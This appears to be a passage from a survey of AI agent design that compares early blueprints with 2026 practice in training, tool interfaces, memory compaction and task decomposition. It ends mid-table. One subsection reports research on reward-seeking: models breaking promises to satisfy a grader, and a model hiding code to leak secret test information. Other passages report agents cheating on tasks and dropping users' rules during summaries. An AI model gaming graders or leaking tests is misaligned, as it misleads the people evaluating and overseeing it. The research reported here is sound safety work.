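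Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected more end-to-end training and thought it would make a big difference. He didn't know of a fair example where handing subproblems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt, and he suspected that people outside the labs built elaborate scaffolds partly because they couldn't train the models themselves. He thought OpenAI would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

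Another participant took a middle position. Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that played Minecraft, had a detailed scaffold, and removing parts of it made the agent worse. This participant argued that because training is expensive, somebody would usually get a task working with a complicated scaffold before a laboratory trained a model to do it, and that the difference between the two approaches might eventually disappear.

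Habryka was right about the main question. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any change to a scaffold, which is far more than a marginal improvement. Christiano did better on some related points. He predicted that the gap between quick answers and written reasoning would keep growing, and that models trained end to end would still use steps and tools that people could recognise. Reasoning models mostly do, though the steps aren't always easy to read, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages shows. The prediction that scaffolds come first and training catches up fits the history of coding agents well, but how much a scaffold still adds has to be measured separately.

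### Learning to please the grader

In GRPO, an automated grader scores each attempt, and that score is the reward. A model can raise its reward by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader checks and satisfying that. Both approaches earn the same reward if the grader checks exactly what the developers want, so training doesn't favor either one, but the second earns more when the grader makes a mistake.

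Kokotajlo's story contains a mild version of this problem. In 2024, a company trains a chatbot to maximise user engagement, which it measures by conversation length, and the chatbot learns to stall. People notice at once and improve the reward. Kokotajlo expected failures of this kind to be obvious and easy to fix.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a less visible form of reward-seeking. They took models from different stages of o3's reinforcement learning, in a run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then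 gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before the researchers added any documents, the later model already broke the promise about 87% of the time. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. Evaluators running a safety test could easily mistake this behavior for a sign that the model values honesty.

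Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, though its strength varied between them. To check the method, they trained three models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target each time on short Python tasks. The main weakness is that all the evidence about change over training comes from one run of one model. The documents may also have favoured one side in ways the researchers didn't notice, and o3's released version went through safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

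Other models show signs of the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader it never mentioned in its reasoning. They also cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. Correcting the reward, as in Kokotajlo's story, helps only when somebody can see that the model has gone wrong, and graders may see nothing wrong with a model that predicts them well.

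Laboratories **kept** reinforcement learning, which is a central part of how they make agents, as Kokotajlo predicted. They **bypassed** his use of games as the main training ground and used mathematics, code and web research instead. They also mostly bypassed joint training of many learned components, and instead train one model inside an agent loop. Drexler's models of human approval are kept too, though DeepSeek could rely on them only for short periods of training. A reward that stays reliable on work that programs cannot check is **not yet built**.

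## Tools and the interface to the computer

Gao's agent needs an input module to turn its observations into text, and an output module to turn its decisions into code, shell commands or key presses. Gao called the choice among these methods "entirely irrelevant" to his argument, because he only had to show that some method would work.

He was right, and engineers have since built agents that use all three kinds of output. But the choice among them greatly affects how well an agent performs. In some tests, the same model solves twice as many tasks through one interface as through another.

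### How a tool call works

The coding agent mini-SWE-agent is a convenient example because it has only one tool: bash, the usual Linux shell, which runs typed commands. In the set-up that SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a widely used coding test, published with its GPT-5 results, the model must reply with a short explanation and exactly one command. Suppose the task is to fix a program that rejects 29 February as a date. An invented run might begin like this:

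1. The model writes that it needs to find the code that reads dates, followed by the command `grep -rn "def parse_date" src/`.
2. The scaffold recognises the command by its formatting, runs it and adds the output to the prompt: `src/dates.py:41:def parse_date(text):`.
3. The model now has a file name and a line number, so its next command is `sed -n '35,70p' src/dates.py`, which prints that part of the file.

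If the search had found nothing, the model would have had to try another name. The scaffold also sends back an error message if a reply contains no command or more than one, stops any command after 60 seconds, and ends the job after 250 steps or $3 of model use.

Many other agents use structured tool calls. The developer gives each tool a name, a description and a list of arguments. To read the same file, the model might output `{"tool": "read_file", "path": "src/dates.py"}`, and the scaffold would check the arguments and call the matching function. The first version of mini-SWE-agent picked commands out of ordinary text, while the second uses structured calls. According to the SWE-bench leaderboard rules, scores from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

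### From a text browser to a common protocol

In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, an early tool-using language model based on GPT-3 that did research through a text-only browser. The model read a written description of each page and replied with commands to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. OpenAI trained it on demonstrations by people using the same browser, then used human comparisons of answers to train a second model to score them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

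WebGPT had a fixed set of commands for one job. Later work made tools more general:

- MRKL (AI21 Labs, May 2022) added a router that sends each part of a question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database.
- ReAct (October 2022) alternated written reasoning with tool calls, so that each result could change the plan.
- Toolformer (Meta, February 2023) had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text and then trained it on the calls that made the following words easier to predict.
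- Function calling (OpenAI, June 2023) let developers describe their own functions and receive the model's requests in a fixed format.
- Screen control (Anthropic, October 2024) let a model work from screenshots and reply with mouse movements and key presses.
- The Model Context Protocol, or MCP (Anthropic, November 2024), gave tools and agents a common way to connect, so developers no longer needed a separate connector for each pairing.

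### Commands designed for models

People use a graphical editor because a bare shell is awkward for large programming jobs. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) suspected that language models also needed software designed for them. They added special commands to the Linux shell. One displayed a file 100 lines at a time, and another replaced a range of lines and showed the result. A syntax checker rejected edits that would break the code. If a search found more than 50 results, the search command listed none of them and suggested a narrower query.

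Yang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of them using SWE-agent and 11.0% using a plain shell, a gain of 7.0 percentage points. The gain was 9.0 points when neither prompt included the example. Their headline gain of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

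They also changed parts of the interface one at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

A difference of three percentage points on this test is only nine bugs, so the smaller differences could be partly chance. The editing command clearly mattered, because without it SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell. More surprisingly, showing search matches one at a time, as editors for people often do, was worse than having no search commands at all. GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or context window.

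GPT-4 Turbo needed help with editing because it often got edits wrong and had trouble recovering. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs included at least one failed edit. Its attempts at editing eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failure that rate dropped to 57.2%. The syntax checker therefore prevented some of the compounding errors that make long tasks hard.

### Back to a plain shell

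In 2025 members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which dropped all the special commands. With Claude Sonnet 4 it fixed 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model using its own private scaffold. mini-SWE-agent later scored 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, according to its project page, and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Vals AI. These scores can't be compared directly with SWE-agent's 18%, because SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of tasks.

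According to the project page, the interface changed because models became more capable and no longer needed much of its special design. Two experiments from 2026 support this. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the agent loop constant and gave four models either bash alone or bash plus a set of file and search tools. The extra tools helped models that were weak at using bash, while models that were good at it worked well with bash alone, at much lower cost. The tool set also included automatic checks on edits, so the experiment measures the combined benefit of the tools and the checks.

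*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces that offered roughly the same abilities. Three models each made ten attempts at each of 65 bug reports through every interface, for 11,700 runs in total. Average success was similar across the interfaces, but reliability varied. With bash alone, the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, had a 2.0% chance of solving a problem in all nine of nine attempts. Simple commands for searching, viewing and editing raised this to 9.4%. The two stronger models gained less. Having a model write Python programs instead of individual commands cut the number of steps by 41.6%, with similar success rates. A special tool for writing down thoughts made little difference.

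Some of SWE-agent's ideas also remain in mini-SWE-agent's instructions. If a command produces more than 10,000 characters, the scaffold shows only the beginning and the end, and adds a suggestion to try a more selective command. The prompt also includes examples of how to edit files from the shell. A plain shell with good instructions is much easier to maintain than a set of custom commands.

Training also affects which tools models use and which work best for them. The scaffold in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tools, but a model typically uses only bash and an editor. Anthropic's models work best with an editor that replaces one piece of text with another, and OpenAI's with one that applies a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. An interface can therefore suit one company's models better than another's, which is one reason evaluators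 like a minimal agent. Epoch AI reports that all current results on the coding benchmark DeepSWE come from mini-SWE-agent.

### Shells, structured tools and screens in 2026

A shell suits a language model because it returns everything as text. *Terminal Agents* (2026) lists program output, error codes, logs and records of changes, none of which needs a separate input module. A shell is also very general. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that coding agents need to read, search, edit and execute, and bash can do all four.

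Agents now use the shell for much more than programming. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for company records. One agent had ready-made MCP tools, another had a web browser, and the third had a shell from which it could send requests directly to each platform. The table shows the share of tasks each completed, with the average cost per task in brackets.

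| Model | MCP tools | Web browser | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

Structured tools failed mostly because the right tool didn't exist. On ServiceNow, the agent had 83 tools, but many tasks required something that none of them could do. It completed less than a fifth of the tasks, whichever model it used. On ERPNext, it had only seven tools and completed more than half. Those seven could create, read, update or delete any kind of record, whereas most of the 83 did one narrow job. Bechard and colleagues used popular MCP servers without modifying them, so the low scores reflect those tool sets and not a limit of the protocol.

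On GitLab, however, the browser agent beat the shell agent with all four models, by about 2 to 10 points. A shell agent also works only if the platform accepts direct requests from programs, as all three platforms here did.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for the shell with newer models. In a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with structured tools and 69.4% with bash. GPT-5.5 went from 45.3% to 67.1%. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the gains were only 7.4 and 4.8 points. Giving the agents both kinds of tool made no detectable difference compared with bash alone. The company benchmark had no structured tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

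Part of the shell's advantage is that one call can do several things. In the simulated company, a typical bash call combined four commands. With structured tools, 16.2% of calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.3% for bash. Even with bash, Opus 4.8 fully solved only 30.0% of the banking, consulting and law tasks, which also require professional judgment that a shell doesn't provide. A shell can also run any code, so Mak and colleagues recommend it only where a company can isolate the agent. Where security rules require a fixed list of permitted actions, they suggest letting the model write programs that call only approved tools.

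*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) is less favourable to the shell. On a single software task, agents failed equally often with MCP tools and with the command line, although the failures cost more with MCP. Only 6 of the 21 runs with MCP tools attached used those tools exclusively, so the comparison does not fully separate the two interfaces.

Some software has no usable interface for programs, so agents have to operate it through the screen. They have improved at this very quickly. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024 and 72.5% in February 2026, according to Greverse. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The usual human baseline is 72.4%. According to gentic.news, the test's developers fixed more than 300 bugs in its tasks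 in 2025, so the earliest and latest scores aren't strictly comparable.

A harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra completed fewer than 72.6% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead at 77.9%, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic tested that model with modified tasks and grading. Astra solved 57.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test of work in the shell. The two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring, so comparing their scores can't establish which interface is better.

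Finding the right button is no longer the main difficulty for the best models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, Astra located the correct item in 92.7% of cases. Keeping track of work across several applications may be harder. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), none of three screen agents completed more than about 11% of phone tasks that involved several apps, which the researchers attributed to the agents seeing only one screenshot at each step. The best shell agent completed 68.9% of the whole test, but the comparison favours shell agents because the researchers chose tasks suited to a command line and the screen agents used much smaller models than the best shell agents.

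*MyPCBench* (2026) found that agents given both a screen and a shell tended to work out an answer in the shell and stop, without carrying out the requested steps on the screen. The researchers had to add an instruction telling agents to use the shell to look things up and the screen to do the work.

### Buying a USB stick

*What 2026 looks like* describes a 2026 in which assistants finally work, so Kokotajlo's example of ordering a USB stick is a concrete test for current agents.

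The closest controlled evidence is an example from Bechard and colleagues, in which three agents tried to order an iPad Pro from a company's internal catalogue. The MCP agent found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket. The browser agent reached the right page but had trouble with an embedded form and never completed the order. The shell agent made formatting mistakes and sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, but it used the error messages to correct itself and placed the order at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

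This is a single order from a catalogue, with no reviews to compare and no card payment. Buying from a public shop adds problems that better models alone don't solve. A user may not want an agent to spend money without asking. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could fill an online shopping basket but handed control back to the user for payment details. A shop may also not want agents as customers. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

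Agents that use a computer also risk causing side effects. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks it had chosen because they tended to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful or unintended results in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. That is a large improvement, but such errors matter more when the agent can spend money with a credit card.

Kokotajlo's date therefore looks about right for the ability to shop, though nobody has shown how often an unsupervised agent buys a sensible USB stick. His other example, a user asking for a personal website, has held up better, since OpenAI now offers a feature that lets Astra build and host one from a prompt. In both examples, his assistant would call a specialized component, a "smart buyer" or a "web dev", whereas current agents can do both tasks with general tools.

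Gao's output module is **kept**, because the model still produces text and a separate program carries out the action. His input module is **kept** for documents and web pages that need conversion, but **absorbed** for screenshots, which current models can process directly. SWE-agent's special commands are largely **absorbed** in models that use a shell well, though weaker models still benefit from them. Kokotajlo's purpose-built shopping component is **bypassed**, because a browser or a shell can be used for both shopping and other work.

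## Memory and learning after training

GPT-3 kept nothing between calls, so any agent built on it needed a memory outside the model. Gao put this memory in the prompt, as a text state that the model summarises and prunes.

Wray, Kirk and Laird wanted to keep the long-term memories of a cognitive architecture, which store facts (semantic memory) and past events (episodic memory). They pointed out that a language model contains the location of the Eiffel Tower but no information about the agent's own goals, plans or surroundings. It also contains nothing newer than its training data, and they thought it infeasible to keep retraining the model on new information.

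Kokotajlo expected people to work on that problem. In the passage about 2025 that Asterisk reprinted, developers are trying to get whole bureaucracies to "do online learning better".

An agent can store experience as text, which a fixed model reads later, or as changes to the model's weights. Engineers have made much more progress with text.

### Choosing what to retrieve

From 2020, researchers connected language models to searchable collections of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version in which a network converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program converts the query the same way, finds the few documents with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. Older methods such as BM25 look for shared words and give rare words more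 weight. They are good at finding exact names but can miss a paraphrase.

Many systems combine search by words with search by meaning, scoring each document by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A document ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for one ranked first by words and tenth by meaning.

Similarity alone is a poor guide to what a character in a story should remember. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model and logged their experiences as sentences. To choose memories for a prompt, the program added up three numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

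score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency decays exponentially with the time since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance comes from the language model, which rates each memory from 1 to 10 when the program stores it. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation. With invented numbers, a character choosing a birthday present for a friend called Ana might have these memories:

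| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana said last week that she had taken up painting | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Passed Ana in the park yesterday | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Lost a job last month | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Ate toast for breakfast | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the ones about the painting and the park. Ranking by recency alone would have put the toast first. The memory about the job stays in the store and can be retrieved in another conversation, whereas Gao's agent might have deleted it.

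MemGPT, also from 2023, gave the model more control over its memory. Charles Packer and colleagues treated the context window like a computer's working memory and an external store like its disk. The model used tool calls to move text between them. When the window was nearly full, the scaffold warned the model and replaced the oldest messages with a summary.

### Longer context windows

Models can now take in much more text at once. GPT-5.4 has a context window of about 1,050,000 tokens, roughly 500 times the size of GPT-3's. As a result, many tasks no longer need a separate memory.

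A model may still make poor use of a long prompt. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% as prompts lengthen, even when they contain all the relevant information. This effect, which researchers call *context rot*, is a reason to shorten the history well before the window is full.

A larger context window can still help overall. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study of agents on day-long tasks, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could keep notes in files with either window. With the larger window, the scaffold could keep the original text for longer, which apparently outweighed any harm from context rot.

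### Compaction and Gao's state

For longer jobs, the standard method is still compaction, which Claude Code and Codex both use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold usually waits until the context window is 90–95% full before it has the model write a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that this shrinks the context by 90–99%. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with everything since (*RECAP*, 2026).

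The way modern scaffolds summarise context is very close to what Gao proposed in 2020. In both designs, the language model condenses its observations into text that becomes the agent's state, and it repeats this as space runs out. The timing differs slightly, since Gao's agent summarises observations as they arrive and a modern scaffold usually waits until it reaches a limit.

A more important difference is what goes into the summary. Gao's state held information about the world, and a separate search program decided what to do next. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 requested decisions or next steps. A summary written from such a prompt is partly a plan, and the agent can't tell which parts came from the environment and which the model made up while summarising.

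Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in summaries from one such system. Only 3.4% of the exact identifiers, such as names and codes, had no source in the tool results or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of the to-do items. These are upper limits, because the automatic judge tended to reject entries that did have a source. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became sending the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't wanted. Of 35 failed runs, 29 went wrong when the agent carried out a summary entry, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence.

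Deleting the unsupported entries raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Wray and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard in 2021, in which an agent would test a language model's replies before storing them.

Even an imperfect summary is much better than cutting off old text. On tasks in simulated phone apps, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history, 76.8% with ordinary summaries and 53.2% with only the most recent history.

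### What compaction loses

The damage from compressing an agent's history depends heavily on whether its work is also saved elsewhere. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

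| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with no summary or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% of the run | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% of the run | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Compacting the history later in a run hurt search agents but not coding agents. A coding agent's progress is in its files, which remain when the history is removed. A search agent's evidence is mostly in the history and builds up during the run, so later compaction can lose more of it. Early in a coding task, having a summary was no better than having none.

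CompAct-Bench is a harsh test. The coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no current agent would need to compress. After compaction, the agent also had only as many actions as the original run had needed to finish, so it could run out if it had to look something up again. The 56.7% is useful for comparing models and tasks, but it probably understates how well agents perform in normal use.

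Salle and colleagues studied more realistic tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed across the range, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper task. No alternative beat an ordinary summary, not even saving the full history in a file for the agent to consult. The study used only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs of each.

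The scores stayed stable even as the summaries lost rules the agent was supposed to follow. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted about one of them on average, and later summaries had nothing to copy the missing rule from. By the tenth summary, nearly two were missing, even though the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

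Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In the program-building runs, cheating had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it began. Still, when a user tells an agent at the start of a long job not to touch something, a later summary may drop that instruction.

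One remedy is to keep such instructions in a file that the scaffold reloads, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md. Another is to train the model to write summaries it can work from, which *CompactionRL* (2026) does by including compaction in reinforcement learning. *RECAP* points out that the reward is a noisy signal of a summary's quality, because success at the end of a run also depends on many later actions and possibly further summaries.

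The timing of compaction could also improve. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the context window is full leaves old mistakes in the prompt for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase information the agent still needs.

### Searching files or an index

Coding agents can already keep long-term notes in ordinary files and search them with shell commands such as grep. This needs no embeddings or special database, and people can read and correct the notes.

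*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a fictional company's archive as it grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. Several systems built on the same model answered 500 questions about the company. On the smallest archive, an agent that browsed and searched the files scored 77.4 and BM25 scored 74.7, a difference that could be due to chance, but the agent used 39 times as many tokens per question as BM25. BM25 moved ahead once the archive reached around 10 million tokens. On the largest archive it scored 50.5, compared with 30.7 for the file agent and 29.9 for embeddings.

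Part of the file agent's decline came from a limit of 80 model calls per question, which it reached on 31% of questions in the full archive. But its accuracy also fell on the questions it finished within the limit. Grep returns every match without ranking them, which is a serious handicap when a word appears in thousands of documents.

Ten million tokens is roughly seven million words, far more than most agents will write in notes to themselves. Files therefore seem adequate for one agent's memory, while an index becomes worthwhile for a company's archive. The agent can search the index with a tool call and read the best results, as Wang and colleagues also recommend.

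The evidence is less clear for past conversations. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher with all ten combinations of model and scaffold. In a second experiment, embeddings scored higher with several of the same combinations when the histories were at full length. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in one experiment and 94.0% in the other, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing between them.

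### Getting better during a long run

*EdgeBench* tested whether agents can use accumulated experience at all. Its 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal proofs, took human experts 57.2 hours on average. Five models worked on each task for twelve hours, with tools for checking their own work and a separate judge that scored whatever they submitted. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed the curve

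*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β),

where *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time needed to reach half of it and β sets the steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 points after two hours to 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

The extremely close fit is weaker evidence for a law of learning than it looks, because the best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps of individual runs. Other S-shaped curves also fit almost as well.

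In a separate, more convincing comparison on 17 tasks, ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous twelve-hour run or six fresh two-hour attempts, and counted the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so the agent benefited from experience in a way that extra attempts alone didn't provide. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions. Only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but they helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0.

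ByteDance also reports that learning speed, meaning the points gained in two hours, doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. It used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, to reduce the effect of prior knowledge. The trend would look the same if newer models had only become better at fixing reported errors.

The agents improved through their prompts, files and feedback while their weights stayed fixed, so this improvement is not lasting learning. *EdgeBench* measures progress within a run and does not test whether spending twelve hours on one task would make an agent better at the next.

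An agent can carry lessons from one task to the next if its scaffold saves them as text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights a memory of earlier outcomes and corrections. With Mistral Large, these agents succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a system with an unchanging document store. Because the weights don't change, the agent has to reread its memory before every task.

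### Changing the weights after release

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adapting an agent through text with adapting it through its weights. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four settings, including one code repository and one database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

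Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting records of earlier attempts into the prompt raised this to 49.4%, more than any method that only changed weights. Combining the records with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, gave the best result, 51.6%. With records alone, the agent often relied on past experience and skipped checking the current task. Continual training with GRPO added only 2.2 points, but it also restored some of those checks.

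In the experiment, text worked better than weight updates for short sequences of related tasks, with a small model and an automatic grader. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite another study of following instructions under adversarial conditions, in which weight updates did better. Weight updates may also do better after thousands of tasks, when the records no longer fit in the prompt.

Updating a deployed model takes computing power, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at others. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is that the model loses its certification, because benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights. If each customer's agent learned separately, a provider would have to repeat at least some of those checks for every copy.

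Laboratories mostly teach skills before release instead. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. This slightly overstates the case, since customers want an agent that is competent on its first day. But the investment suggests that laboratories weren't counting on models learning on the job soon. Most deployed agents still run on fixed weights, although Kokotajlo was right that people would be working on online learning by 2025.

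Text memory has been **kept**. Gao's summarised and pruned state survives almost unchanged as compaction, and laboratories have begun to train models to write better summaries. Wray and colleagues' separate long-term memory also survives, as files and searchable stores, but their step of converting knowledge into an internal format is **bypassed** because language models can read plain text. Lasting learning through weight updates works in small experiments but is **not yet built** as a dependable part of general-purpose agents.

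## Dividing a task among many model calls

Compaction lets one agent keep working after its context window fills up. An engineer can also split a long task among several model calls, each with its own context window. Three of the blueprints proposed this, for different reasons. Ought wanted reasoning in pieces small enough for a person to check. Kokotajlo expected programs made of many model calls to do things a single call couldn't. Drexler thought a growing set of specialised services could do the work people expected of one general agent, and do it more safely.

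### Three designs

The method of Paul Christiano's that Ought built on is called iterated distillation and amplification. It repeats a cycle:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the results into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches a new model to give such answers directly, and the new model replaces the old one in step 2.

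The first three steps are the amplification and the fourth is the distillation. If *H* is the person and *M*ₖ is the model after *k* rounds, then

*M*ₖ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(*H*, *M*ₖ)).

A model that can answer one-minute questions might help a person answer ten-minute questions, and the next model would learn to answer those alone. The person only has to split questions and combine answers, which is supposed to keep the model trustworthy as it improves. Even if the questions split well, each new model may copy the process imperfectly, and the errors can grow with each round.

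In September 2022, after experiments with human workers, Ought released a library for writing and debugging programs that combine many language model calls. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from the same month, covers recursive question-answering, debate between models, and ways to check answers and individual reasoning steps.

Kokotajlo told Asterisk that bureaucracies seemed to him the obvious next step after written reasoning. One agent would call another, and a further agent would review the work. He now considers bureaucracies basically the same as agent frameworks. His design only requires the whole system to give better answers, even if a person can't follow the pieces.

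Drexler's design would divide work by skill among separate products, each built for one kind of task. In Ought's design, any worker could replace any other, since they differ only in the question they receive.

### A branching problem for GPT-3

EleutherAI tried factored cognition on GPT-3 with functions that call other functions. One set in its post starts from a function *f*(*x*) that simplifies to 8*x* + 4. The other two functions build on it:

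- *g*(*x*) is five times *f*(*x* + 2) plus twice *f*(*x* − 1)
- *h*(*x*) is *g*(*x* + 3) plus twice *g*(*x* − 3)

To find *h*(0), the method works down the tree and back up:

1. GPT-3 lists what *h*(0) depends on, which is *g*(3) and *g*(−3).
2. It does the same for each of these. *g*(3) needs *f*(5) and *f*(2), and *g*(−3) needs *f*(−1) and *f*(−4).
3. It evaluates the four calls to *f*, which come to 44, 20, −4 and −28.
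4. It combines them: *g*(3) = 5 × 44 + 2 × 20 = 260, and *g*(−3) = 5 × (−4) + 2 × (−28) = −76.
5. It combines those: *h*(0) = 260 + 2 × (−76) = 108.

A program controls the order of the steps and passes values between them. Each step is a separate call to GPT-3, with the definitions and any values it needs in the prompt.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 22.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
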